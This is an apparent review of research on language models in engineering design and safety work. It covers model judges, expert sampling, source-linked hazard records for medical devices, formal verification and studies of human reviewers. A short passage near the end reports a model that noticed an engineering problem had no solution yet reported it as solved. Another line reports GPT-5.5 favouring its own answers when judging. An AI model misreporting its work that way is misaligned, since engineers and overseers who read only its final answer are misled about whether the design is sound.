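The apparent benefit of combining 30 answers may be partly due to the use of different error measures. The researchers used the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight, for single answers and the mean absolute error for combined answers. For the same two errors of 10% and 50%, the first measure gives 36% and the second gives 30%. This doesn't affect comparisons within a column of the table.

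The true values also need human review. The ventilator's performance appears as 750 ml/kg, which would be about 52 litres of air per breath for a 70 kg adult, but adult lungs hold about 6 litres. The correct figure is probably 750 ml per breath.

People did better on usability than GPT-4o with the database. Both named likely problems with the 12 designs, and software compared their words with the problems recorded in the project documents. The people scored 81 and the model 72. The similarity score measures shared vocabulary more than insight, and some of the matched keywords, such as "portable" and "modular", aren't problems.

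The researchers also asked the system to improve the nozzle of a Dyson hairdryer. It suggested internal vanes and predicted 10 to 15% more airflow and 6 to 12% less noise. They built the nozzle and measured 10% more airflow and 3% less noise on average. The engineers could then put the measured result in the design record instead of the forecast, though one nozzle can't show how reliable such predictions are.

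### A fair comparison with people

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones can agree more closely with experts. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other, and GPT-6 Astra's had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. The weakest model's correlation was 0.43, and stronger models agreed more closely with the experts. Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on for both the experts and the models, and it is probably the closest of the six to whether an engineering design will work.

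A model can appear to match people because of how researchers compare them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of program code. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the students agreed with each other at 0.23. A model agreed with the students' median rating at 0.28, so it seemed to do better than a person. But a median is easier to agree with than one person's ratings because it smooths out individual quirks. When the researchers compared each student with the median of the other eight, agreement rose to 0.40, above the model's 0.28.

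He and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in the same way on three software tasks. All three fell below the human level in nearly every overall comparison, and they scored only 0.17 to 0.19 on readability. Two systems that combined ratings from several agents or judging strategies scored 0.52 and 0.46 on readability, statistically indistinguishable from the students' scores, but fell below the human level on most other criteria.

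Models from the same generation can also disagree about which product is best. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and three models compared the same answers to medical questions. The researchers measured how closely each model's ranking matched the specialists' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.267 and GPT-5.5 averaged −0.200, partly because GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers. The same bias could affect a design team that uses one model to both generate and score its concepts. In *TO-Agents*, the researchers chose a judge trained separately from the model that revised the designs. This should reduce the bias, though it doesn't show that the judge is right.

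### How the scale, prompt and model change a verdict

A team that uses a model judge has to choose a rating scale, a prompt and a model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measures how much these choices affect the results. Ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of more than 500 sentences each, using four scales and three levels of detail in the prompt, for a total of 120 versions of the judge. The researchers converted every rating to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared it with the average rating from 10 or 15 people.

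The judges were accurate overall, with average ratings that differed from people's by only 0.11 points. But changing only the scale could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, mostly when the scale ran from −3 to 3. The researchers suspect the models treat zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Changing only the model could shift the average by up to 0.53 points.

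A shift that affects every concept equally doesn't change the ranking, but it matters when a team compares scores with a fixed limit, such as a risk priority number of 125, or combines scores from different models. The shift may also differ between concepts. GLM-5.3 was the best toxicity judge under four combinations of scale and prompt, but ninth of ten under two others.

In a second task, the models were given the correct answers to difficult questions and judged whether 600 responses were right. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, or about 21 errors. Prompt length barely changed the number of errors but changed their type. Wrong answers accepted as correct made up 81.3% of the errors with a short prompt (about 17 of 21) and 52.4% with a long, detailed prompt (about 11 of 21).

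This difference would matter in design review because an engineer will probably notice and object when a judge rejects a sound requirement, but a wrong requirement that the judge accepts may go into the record unchallenged. A team should therefore measure both kinds of error before it relies on a judge. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the average deviation from people's ratings by more than a third.

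Sentences and quiz answers are simpler than product designs, and the judges were less consistent on toxicity, where people also disagreed more. Scores for usability or sustainability may therefore be even more sensitive to the set-up, though Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't test this.

### Expert review of a sample

If a model's scores are useful but biased, a team can have experts score a random sample and use the results to correct the rest. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a way to do this and to calculate how large the sample should be. In the simplest case, the estimate is:

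Estimated expert average = model's average for all items + average difference (expert minus model) in the sample

If a model gives 2,000 failure modes an average severity of 7.3 and experts score a random sample of them 3.2 points lower on average than the model did, the estimated average for the whole list is 4.1. Because the sample is random, the estimate is valid even if the model's scores are inaccurate, though the experts then have to review more items for the same precision.

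Let N be the number of items the model scores and n\* the number that experts would have to review without a model to get the precision the team wants. Let r be the correlation between the model's scores and the experts'. Kim's equation then gives the number of expert reviews needed:

n = N × (1 − r²) / (N / n\* − r²)

In Kim's example, N is 2,000, n\* is 200 and r² is 0.70 (a correlation of about 0.84), so the team needs 65 expert reviews instead of 200. With the correlation of 0.59 that GPT-6 Astra reached on research ideas, the team would need about 135. A small pilot study can overestimate the correlation, so Kim advises planning with a cautious figure.

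Experts can save more time by reviewing more items from groups where the model is less reliable. In Kim's example of two groups of 500 items, with an r² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, experts spend the least time if they review 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second. This saves at most about 13% over an equal split in the cases Kim calculated.

The method treats expert ratings as correct and assumes one expert per item. If two experts would give the same failure mode scores of 3 and 8, the formula gives a precise estimate of a quantity that isn't well defined.

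### When a sample is not enough

Sampling works for questions about averages, such as whether a model tends to overestimate costs or what share of 2,000 draft requirements are too vague to test. It is unsafe for finding a single dangerous item. In Kim's example, experts read 65 of 2,000 items, so they would have about a 97% chance of missing a fatal failure mode that the model had scored as trivial.

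Finding no dangerous items in the sample of 65 wouldn't be much reassurance either, because the usual 95% upper limit on the dangerous share would be about 4.5%, which allows for roughly 90 dangerous items in the full list.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives similar advice for software. A review of about 100 cases can't give a stable rate for rare failures, and people should keep reviewing cases that are new, ambiguous or have serious consequences. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) offers a partial remedy. When a model fails only once in 1,000 or 10,000 cases, a simple random sample has to be very large to measure the failure rate. But failures tend to cluster, so researchers can sample more heavily where they expect them. This method estimates how often failures happen but doesn't identify every one.

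For a list of hazards, the team could have experts read every item that might affect the dose, the patient's breathing or another critical function, and only a sample of the rest. The team shouldn't use the model's severity scores to choose the items for full review, because the experts are looking for items that the model has scored too low. For an infusion pump, "The screen dims after a battery change" might look trivial, but a dim screen could prevent a nurse from reading the decimal point in the dose.

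Full review is also feasible for many lists. The radiotherapy team read all 190 of its candidate failure modes, and sampling would have saved too little effort to justify the risk of missing one.

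## Three proposals for making model output easier to check

Sampling reduces the number of items experts must read. Three proposals from 2026 try instead to make each item easier to judge. One requires a human decision after every prompt, another attaches source documents to every safety item, and the third has the model write equations that engineers inspect before software picks a design. Some people would go further and let machines do most of the checking, and recent proofs about software strongly support their position.

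### A decision after every prompt

In *Structured prompting for design for multi-X*, Mercieca, Farrugia and Borg (2026) asked six mechanical design engineers to develop a 3D-printed prosthetic knee cover with ChatGPT-5. The cover is a shell that protects an artificial leg and gives it shape. It had to be light, look right on the leg and leave access for maintenance. "Multi-X" means designing for several aims at once, such as safety, easy assembly and low environmental impact.

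Each engineer framed the problem, generated concepts, evaluated them and refined the result, first with their own prompts and then again with a seven-part template. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part of the template | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role and intent | Gives the model a role and a goal | Act as a design researcher and compare fastenings |
| Input structure | Sorts the facts into labelled fields | User: cycles to work. Constraint: under 300 g |
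| Task logic | Sets the kind of reasoning | Compare three fastenings, then rank them |
| Output format | Sets the form of the answer | A table with one row per fastening |
| Decision node | The engineer selects or merges options | Keep the magnets, drop the straps |
| Carry-forward artefact | Takes the chosen result into the next prompt | "Two halves, held together by magnets" |
| Rules | Apply to every prompt | State all assumptions |

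Each activity takes three prompts to explore the options, organise them and choose one. The engineer makes a decision after each answer, so a full run has 12 decisions.

In a long chat, ideas that the engineer never accepted remain in the context, and a late answer can depend on an early mistake. With the template, each new prompt starts from something a person has chosen. The template might have helped with Bulldog, where Claude answered every prompt separately and priced one vehicle at 15 times the cost of owning the whole fleet. An engineer who had to include the vehicle's price in the fleet prompt would have seen the two figures together.

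Carrying results forward can also spread an error. If the engineer accepts the magnets without checking that they hold, every later prompt will present them as settled, and the model is unlikely to revisit them.

The six engineers each did four activities with and without the template, and one researcher coded the 48 transcripts. When the engineers wrote their own prompts, the conversations were mostly about user experience and safety. Trade-offs came up mainly during evaluation, often as a brief remark about a single aim. With the template, manufacture, assembly and sustainability made up about half of the aims mentioned. Trade-offs appeared in all four activities and scored higher for depth, on a scale from 0 to 3 where explicit comparisons between several aims score higher. A high-scoring trade-off might be that a thinner wall makes the cover lighter and quicker to print but more likely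 to crack when the user kneels.

With the template, it was also easier to trace the engineers' decisions to their reasons, but they considered slightly fewer options and found the process more demanding. Their comments were typically along the lines of "more work but more structured". Mercieca and colleagues suggest using open prompts to explore ideas and the template to narrow them down.

Everyone used their own prompts first, so they had already worked through the problem once when they got the template. The researchers chose this order to keep the template from influencing those prompts, but using two separate groups would have avoided both that influence and the practice effect. They point out that tiredness could have offset the benefit of practice. The coder could probably tell which transcripts came from the template, and the participants were university researchers rather than practising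 designers.

A bigger problem is that the template requires trade-offs between named aims and the study then counts them, so a model that follows instructions will score higher even if its trade-offs are wrong. The study didn't test whether the thinner wall would crack or count how many errors the engineers caught at their decision nodes.

It also can't separate the effect of the decision node from that of the other six parts. A better test would give two groups the same template but remove the decision node for one group, plant errors in the model's answers, and count how many end up in the final design. The result would depend on whether people use the pause to check the answer or just move on.

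### A source link for every safety item

A decision node gives the engineer a chance to check an answer but doesn't provide evidence to check it against. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, an August 2026 paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, proposes a framework that would provide this evidence for medical devices.

The researchers began by reviewing 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. They sorted the papers by main method:

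| Main method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Prompts alone | 38 |
| Discussion, without a full implementation | 26 |
| Retrieving documents for the model to use | 15 |
| Knowledge graphs, which store links such as hazard to cause | 8 |
| Training a model further | 3 |

Only 23 of the 90 papers relied mainly on retrieval or knowledge graphs, the methods best suited to connecting a statement to its source. FMEA was the most common task, with 29 papers, including 8 of the 15 that used retrieval.

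The studies that used prompts alone reported recurring problems, such as missed rare hazards, duplicates, generic entries and weak remedies. More recent systems split the work into steps or use one model to find faults in another's output. Some use a model only to look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a safety claim. For the claim that a pump's alarm warns the nurse of a blockage in time, a defeater might be that the pressure rises too slowly at very low flow.

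The review wasn't fully systematic, and the researchers assigned each paper to one method even if it used several. They cite only three papers as examples of work directly on medical devices, two of which are the radiotherapy studies by Nair and colleagues and by Sarchosoglou and colleagues.

One proposal is to store each draft hazard, failure mode or remedy as a "source-linked safety item" with 11 fields. The model drafts the item's statement from retrieved documents, automated checks add warnings, and a qualified expert accepts, rejects, edits, merges or splits the item.

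The paper's example is a change to the software that detects blockages in an infusion pump. Suppose engineers raise the pressure at which the alarm sounds because nurses complain of false alarms. The table follows the paper's example, with some invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item ID | HS-1 |
| Item type | Hazardous situation |
| Device link | Blockage detection and alarm |
| Source evidence | Requirement for alarm timing, version 3; earlier FMEA row on blockages; test of alarm delay at 100 ml/h; complaint about a late alarm |
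| Generated statement | A late alarm may leave a patient without enough of the drug, and staff may not respond in time |
| Rationale | The higher pressure limit may delay the alarm at low flow |
| Assumptions | Staff rely mainly on the alarm to notice a blockage |
| Uncertainty flags | No test at low flow; may duplicate an existing item |
| Reviewer decision | Edit, then merge with the existing item |
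| Reviewer justification | The existing item covers blockages but not this cause |
| Change history | Linked to the software change; engineers must repeat the alarm test and get new approval |

The warning about low flow is the most useful entry, because the alarm sounds only once the blocked tubing has stretched far enough:

Alarm delay = extra fluid in the stretched tubing / flow rate

Say the tubing takes up 0.20 ml before the pressure reaches the old limit and 0.25 ml before it reaches the new one. At 100 ml/h, the delay rises from 7.2 to 9 seconds, which would probably pass a test. At 0.1 ml/h, it rises from 2 hours to 2.5 hours. A reviewer who saw only "alarm delay verified by test" might approve the change. With the link, the reviewer can open the report and see that nobody ran the test at low flow.

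The calculation also points to a hazard that the item omits. When the blockage clears, the stretched tubing can push the extra fluid into the patient all at once. At 0.1 ml/h, 0.25 ml is two and a half hours' worth of the drug, so the higher limit also increases the possible overdose. None of the 11 fields would lead a reviewer to this hazard. Source links make it easier to check the items on a list, but they don't help reviewers find missing ones.

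A link can also point to a document that doesn't support the statement, as happened when the radiotherapy chatbot cited the wrong sections of a guideline. The Fraunhofer researchers want experts to rate each source as direct support, partial support, no support or contradiction. This takes time. If each of the 190 candidate failure modes in the radiotherapy study had four sources, as the pump item does, reviewers would have 760 links to open. Software could confirm that each document exists and is the current version, leaving experts to judge whether it supports the claim.

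### How the researchers plan to test the framework

The framework is still a proposal and has no results. The institute plans to build and evaluate it in a project called MedSafe, with at least two kinds of device: one without AI, such as a pump's alarm system, and one that is connected or contains AI. The cases would be new or unpublished, so that the answers are less likely to be in the models' training data.

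Experts would first write their own analysis of each device as a baseline. The researchers would measure coverage as the share of the experts' items that the framework also finds. Experts would then judge what share of the generated items are correct, relevant, duplicate or unsupported by the evidence. The researchers would also measure the share of accepted items with sufficient evidence, the share of items linked to requirements, tests or similar records, how much time the experts need, and how useful they find the help. A longer list of hazards would not count as a success by itself.

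The plan compares prompts alone, retrieval, and the full framework, but it mentions expert review only as part of the full framework. If the full framework does best, the expert review may be the reason. A fairer comparison would have similar experts spend the same number of hours on the output of each system.

The planned measures don't show how often a reviewer approves a wrong item, because they use the experts' own judgment as the standard. The team could measure this by planting errors, as Nealon and colleagues did when they deleted slices of a tumour contour.

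### Equations that engineers can inspect

In the quadcopter and line-following robot study described earlier, Wilhelm and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the constraints and objectives that an optimiser used to choose the parts. Together with the equations behind them, these form an "engineering model", which is a mathematical model, not a language model.

The quadcopter needs eight types of part, with 33 to 96 candidates for each, which gives more than 77 billion combinations. GPT-5.5 received the design requirements, a list of the properties in the parts catalogues and an example of the format. A designer then corrected its draft, for instance by adding a missing rule about shaft diameters or asking for a better description of the motor. The final version has 34 constraints. The optimiser searched the combinations and returned those for which no alternative improves cost, speed or payload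 without worsening one of the other two.

An engineer can read 34 constraints, but not 77 billion designs. One constraint is that the quadcopter must hover for at least ten minutes with a 300 g load. It depends on two equations:

P = (m × g)^(3/2) / (η × √(2 × ρ × A))

t = α × E / (P + 5)

P is the power needed to hover, in watts, m is the total mass, g is gravity, ρ is the density of air and A is the area that the propellers sweep. The efficiency η is 0.55. In the second equation, t is the flight time in hours, E is the battery's listed energy in watt-hours, and α is the usable share of that energy, set at 0.80. The electronics need 5 watts.

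A quadcopter that weighs 1 kg with its load and has four propellers 12.7 cm across needs about 158 watts to hover. With a 30 watt-hour battery, it flies for 0.80 × 30 / 163 = 0.147 hours, or 8.8 minutes, and fails the constraint. If the designer assumed that all of the battery's energy was usable (α = 1), the answer would be 11.0 minutes and it would pass. It would also pass, with 10.4 minutes, if α stayed at 0.80 and the efficiency was 0.65.

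GPT-5.5's written equations show the values it assumed, which a list of parts alone would not have shown. An engineer can find the 0.80, ask where it came from and replace it with a measurement. Each correction then applies to every design the optimiser considers.

### Why feasibility depends on the engineering model

GPT-5.5 chose the parts directly for 30 designs, making five attempts at each of three goals for each of the two robots. Under the final engineering models, 23 of the designs broke at least one constraint. The other seven couldn't be fully checked, mostly because the catalogue didn't list the continuous power of the chosen motor. None of the 30 could therefore be verified as feasible, though some of those seven might fly.

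The test was also hard on GPT-5.5, because it hadn't seen the constraints by which the researchers would judge its designs. Some were based on choices that another engineer might have made differently. An expert who had not seen the AI-assisted model wrote a separate one for the line-following robot, and the researchers tested each model's best designs under the other:

| Best designs according to | Number | Met the other model's constraints |
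|---|---|---|
| The expert's model | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| The AI-assisted model | 34 | 7 (21%) |

Most designs from the expert's model therefore failed the AI-assisted model or couldn't be fully checked against it, and the AI-assisted designs did even worse under the expert's constraints. The biggest disagreement was over the battery. The AI-assisted model allowed for losses and used only part of the listed energy, while the expert's counted all of it. Wilhelm and colleagues don't treat either model as the truth. Running a robot until its battery is flat would be a good way to settle how much of the listed energy is usable.

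The corrections mattered as much as the choice of author. The fifth draft for the line-following robot was the first to include all three goals, and the optimiser found 43 best designs under it. Later drafts added drag at the rear contact point, used more cautious constants and incorporated lessons from physical observations. Under the final version, 19 of the 43 designs were infeasible and there were better designs than the other 24. An engineer who had stopped at the fifth draft would have had a mathematically sound guarantee for 43 designs that turned out not to be among the best.

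An optimiser can make a bad constraint more harmful because it searches for extremes. If the equations overstate what small batteries can do, the cheapest designs will tend to rely on that error.

### The case for machine checks

If people only have to read the constraints, they may not need to read a model's output at all. Engineers already judge many designs by simulation. For example, they check a temperature controller by running it and measuring how quickly the temperature reaches the target and how far it overshoots, which is hard to tell from the settings.

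*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built on this principle. It has 101 design tasks in nine fields, from robotics to structures, and a script tests each answer, often by running a simulation. The script doesn't compare answers to a key, because a design task can have endless correct answers.

A simulator can also give the model feedback on its errors. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the 2025 test, passed 34% of the tasks on average. On a subset of 71 tasks, it passed almost 60% after ten rounds of feedback. The scores are out of date, but they show that a model can correct many of its mistakes before anyone reads a draft. Feedback didn't help in some fields, and the models still failed every analogue chip task after ten rounds.

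The researchers also sorted the errors of three models by hand. For two of the models, about a third of the errors were violations of constraints stated in the task, and machines are well suited to catching these. Arithmetic errors made up at most 9% of any model's errors.

Proofs can give stronger evidence than simulations. In formal verification, a person or a model writes a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. The checker is unaffected by persuasive wording, which can mislead a tired reviewer. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that formal verification is better than having people review AI-written code. When models write the proofs, Kleppmann wrote, "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

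Less than a year later, the idea worked on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to try to make it crash. The team turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the program would not crash on any input up to a set size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes.

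There are about 10²⁴ possible inputs that are just ten bytes long, and a proof covers all of them, while a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction. The Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit.

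OpenNET put the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, put it at a billion. Either length is too much for anyone to read, but a proof checker can check the proofs without a person reading them.

Claude also used the method to prove that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common way of compressing data, follows the published standard, so the method isn't limited to crashes. It also works on more than one type of processor. The Anthropic proofs are for RISC-V chips, but Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof that covers a whole program on the much more common x86 type.

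An infusion pump's software could benefit from the same approach. A proof that the motor never runs faster than the rate the nurse confirmed, whatever keys anyone presses, would be better evidence than a code review or any number of tests. Where engineers can state a property exactly and proving it is practical, having people read the code to check that property is a poor substitute for proof.

### What a passed check leaves open

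Such a proof would also hold for a pump that delivers 55 ml/h instead of 5 because the nurse struck the 5 key twice and then confirmed the rate. The software wouldn't crash, and the motor would match the confirmed rate exactly. Someone first has to think of this hazard and decide how the pump should handle it, perhaps by refusing any rate above a limit for the drug. Claude could then prove that the pump always enforces the limit, but not that the limit is right for the patient or that a nurse in an emergency won't need to exceed it.

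Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, distinguish two questions that a proof checker can't answer: whether the mathematical description matches the real program, and whether the stated property is what people want. Their examples are convincing, even though they work for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, and so have an interest in these questions being difficult.

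In one case, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude largely reproduced the textbook method from a research paper. The description passed every check but barely reflected how Etcd works. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the actual code. Similarly, the alarm requirement sounds as though it came from a standard but has no basis in the actual pump.

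The other example starts with a deliberate mistake, the claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A model that translates mathematics into formal language added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number gives 3^x = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, anything follows from a premise that is never true, so the false statement became provable.

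A pump requirement can fail in the same way. An example is "If the line is blocked and the pressure never rises, the alarm shall sound within one second." In a description where a blockage always raises the pressure, the condition never occurs, so a pump with no alarm would pass. A reviewer could find the flaw by asking for one realistic case in which the condition holds.

Having a second model review the output helps only partly. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, model judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

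The Anthropic proofs avoid much of this problem because they apply to the compiled program rather than to a model's description of it, and their specifications come from tests that the libraries already had. However, most of the proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. They also assume that the real processor and operating system behave like the mathematical versions in the proof. This is reasonable for a processor, whose instructions have exact written definitions, but a pump's tubing or a robot's battery has no such definition, so engineers have to measure how it behaves.

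The simulation benchmark also required a lot of human review, but people reviewed the tasks rather than the answers. Contributors wrote a description, scoring rules, a test script and a working reference design for each task. An AI model screened the submissions for missing information, reviewers then worked through them with the contributors, and faculty experts reviewed those that passed. A company that wants to replace reading with simulation would have to do similar work for its own products. That work is more worthwhile for checking many designs against the same requirements than for checking a single pump.

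Models are also getting better at finding faults that nobody has written a rule against. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break the unwritten rules of how software should work, usually without triggering the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding these bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. The engineers who own the software still have to decide whether they want a given unwritten rule. Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, notes that even formally verified systems can have bugs.

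Proofs and simulations like these verify that a design meets its criteria, but they don't validate the criteria. A simulator could confirm that Bulldog starts at −20 °C even though the model invented that temperature, and it would do the same for −40 °C.

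## Experiments on people who follow or check a model's advice

Someone still has to question invented figures such as Bulldog's −20 °C, so the quality of a design depends on how well people check a model's output. In one early experiment, people followed all of the model's building instructions without checking them.

### A hackathon with ChatGPT in charge

In October 2023, six pairs of engineers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology had 48 hours to build a device that would fire a foam Nerf dart as far as possible. The device had to be free-standing, with no external power or air supply, and each team had one shot that counted. *ChatGPT as an inventor* (Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues) compares five pairs of fifth-year students with a sixth pair, two new PhD students who carried out ChatGPT's instructions. The PhD students could report test results and ask for clarification, but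 could not make suggestions. They used GPT-4 for nearly all of their 97 prompts. *The TrollLabs open hackathon dataset* (Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues, 2024) contains the rules and the chat log.

| Team | Launcher | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | Compressed air in a plastic bottle | 37.7 m |
| ChatGPT's team | Spring in a metal tube | 14.8 m |
| Team 2 | Spring in a metal tube | 8.1 m |
| Team 1 | Compressed air in a fire extinguisher | 6.6 m |
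| Team 4 | Elastic bands and a paper plane | 5.1 m |
| Team 5 | Slingshot made of balloons | 0.1 m |

Second place is a good result for a 2023 model, but each team had only one shot, so luck could have strongly affected the ranking. Cold weather also impaired the rubbery parts of at least two rival launchers.

ChatGPT's early ideas were strong. It proposed five workable ways to launch the dart, using compressed air, a spring, a slingshot, gravity or centrifugal force. It also solved practical problems. When the pair reported that the spring bent sideways under compression, ChatGPT identified this as buckling and suggested putting a tube around the spring.

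ChatGPT's first choice was compressed air, which the winners also used. When the pair reported that their bike pump was broken and that they had no coupler to fit the valve, ChatGPT immediately switched to a spring. It didn't suggest looking for another pump or printing a coupler, although the workshop had 3D printers. Ege and colleagues concluded that it treated a minor setback as a failure and gave up a promising idea too early. Compressed air didn't guarantee success, however, since Team 1 used it and managed only 6.6 m.

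Later, ChatGPT had the opposite problem and kept refining the spring launcher after the improvements had stopped. It tried another concept only when the organisers had the pair ask for one, so the decisions were not entirely ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT also made the launcher more complicated than necessary. A geared motor pulled out the trigger pin, which a person could have done by hand, and at one point ChatGPT proposed another motor to compress the spring. The two builders were embarrassed because they couldn't tell the other teams that these weren't their ideas. Team 2 also used a motor for its trigger, but that team worked in the same room and may have copied the idea.

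Ege and colleagues believe that a little critical thinking by the pair would have drastically improved the result. That is plausible, but the hackathon couldn't test it because no team used ChatGPT while making its own decisions.

Nobody seems to have repeated the hackathon with a current model. The most similar later studies replace the two builders with software and address much harder problems. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes a system that designed the foundation of a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine, with each proposal checked by physics software. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, gave the design Approval in Principle, an early approval that comes before detailed certification.

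Current models make mistakes that a reviewer needs to catch. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tested agents based on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 26 engineering tasks, and in one run an agent identified a correction but failed to make it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a model notices that a problem has no solution but still reports it as solved, so someone who read only the final answer would not see the warning.

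### Engineers who could refuse the advice

Engineers can normally reject a suggestion, and *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) tested when they do. Ninety people, mostly engineering students, each chose the better of two jet engine brackets 30 times. They saw 3D models, graphs and a suggestion that supposedly came from an optimisation model but was actually chosen by the researchers. Fifteen suggestions favoured the better bracket, six favoured the worse one, and nine were random picks between two equally good brackets.

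In the first experiment, 33 people chose between brackets by weighing mass against deformation under load. The median participant chose the better bracket 73% of the time when the advice was right and 83% of the time when it was wrong. Participants' overall accuracy was 76%, slightly better than the 71% they would have got by always following the advice, but they often ignored good suggestions.

Some of the participants' "errors" may have been sound engineering. The answer key ranked the brackets without prioritizing any objective, but some participants put strength first because the part was for an aircraft. The experiment also had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped.

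The suggestions had more influence when the two brackets were equally good. Participants then chose the suggested one 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the second experiment, 57 other people also had to consider printing time, and the figure fell to about 45%. Many of them said they ranked the objectives and considered them in order. Engineers with clear priorities may be harder to sway, but the comparison is loose because the experiments took place two years apart with different people and brackets.

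### How many errors reviewers catch

No controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many known errors practising engineers catch in a model's draft requirements, selection criteria or failure modes, so the best evidence comes from related tasks.

In a code review experiment, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and asked 29 developers, all but one of them professionals, to review up to three programs each. The developers did some reviews by hand and started others from a review by GPT-4. In a third condition, they started from a review that the researchers had written to list every planted fault but presented as AI-generated. Each condition had 24 reviews.

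| | By hand | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews had already found 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers found few others themselves. They reported more issues in total, but the extra ones tended to be minor. GPT-4 missed serious faults, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. The AI reviews showed no sign of saving time, though the differences in time were not statistically significant.

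The complete review shows that people make good use of accurate help. But every point in it was true, so the experiment doesn't show whether developers would have rejected false ones.

A more recent experiment is closer to engineering design but used novices. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 computer engineering students inspected two sets of about 40 requirements for video games. Each set contained about 20 faults, such as vague wording or contradictory numbers. Half of the students could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o or GPT-4.1) in the first session and the other half in the second. With ChatGPT, their detection score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, was about 8% lower, and they took about as long. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only weak evidence that ChatGPT did harm, but it does not suggest that ChatGPT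 helped. People had written the requirements, so the students were using ChatGPT as an assistant rather than checking text it had drafted.

The closest professional comparison for errors in a model's own output comes from teaching. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If the same holds for FMEA, a reviewer is more likely to notice a severity of 9 that should be 5 than a 7 that should be 5.

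Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers, who all saw student work with a wrong grade. Some believed a colleague had given the grade, and others believed an AI had. They corrected lenient grades at similar rates either way, but were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. The researchers suspect that people take strictness as a sign of competence. Reviewers might be less likely to correct the models' high severity scores for the radiotherapy software for the same reason, though nobody has tested this on engineers.

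In engineering case studies, people have caught serious errors. In *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (2026), a designer noticed that plausible advice on wiring a heat pump omitted requirements of the US electrical code. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a physicist working with an AI on a particle detector found circular reasoning and an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two. Neither case shows what share of the errors these experts caught, because nobody planted errors and any they missed are unknown.

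### When the model is the better reviewer

GPT-4's reviews gave the developers limited help, but current models are much stronger reviewers, at least of short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated a study in which models rejected many correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code. Under the original scoring, newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, but many of those labels were wrong. The benchmark's checking code had never run some of its tests, and a further 79 faulty programs had passed an audit of the labels. With corrected labels, the models rejected only 5.9% of the correct programs.

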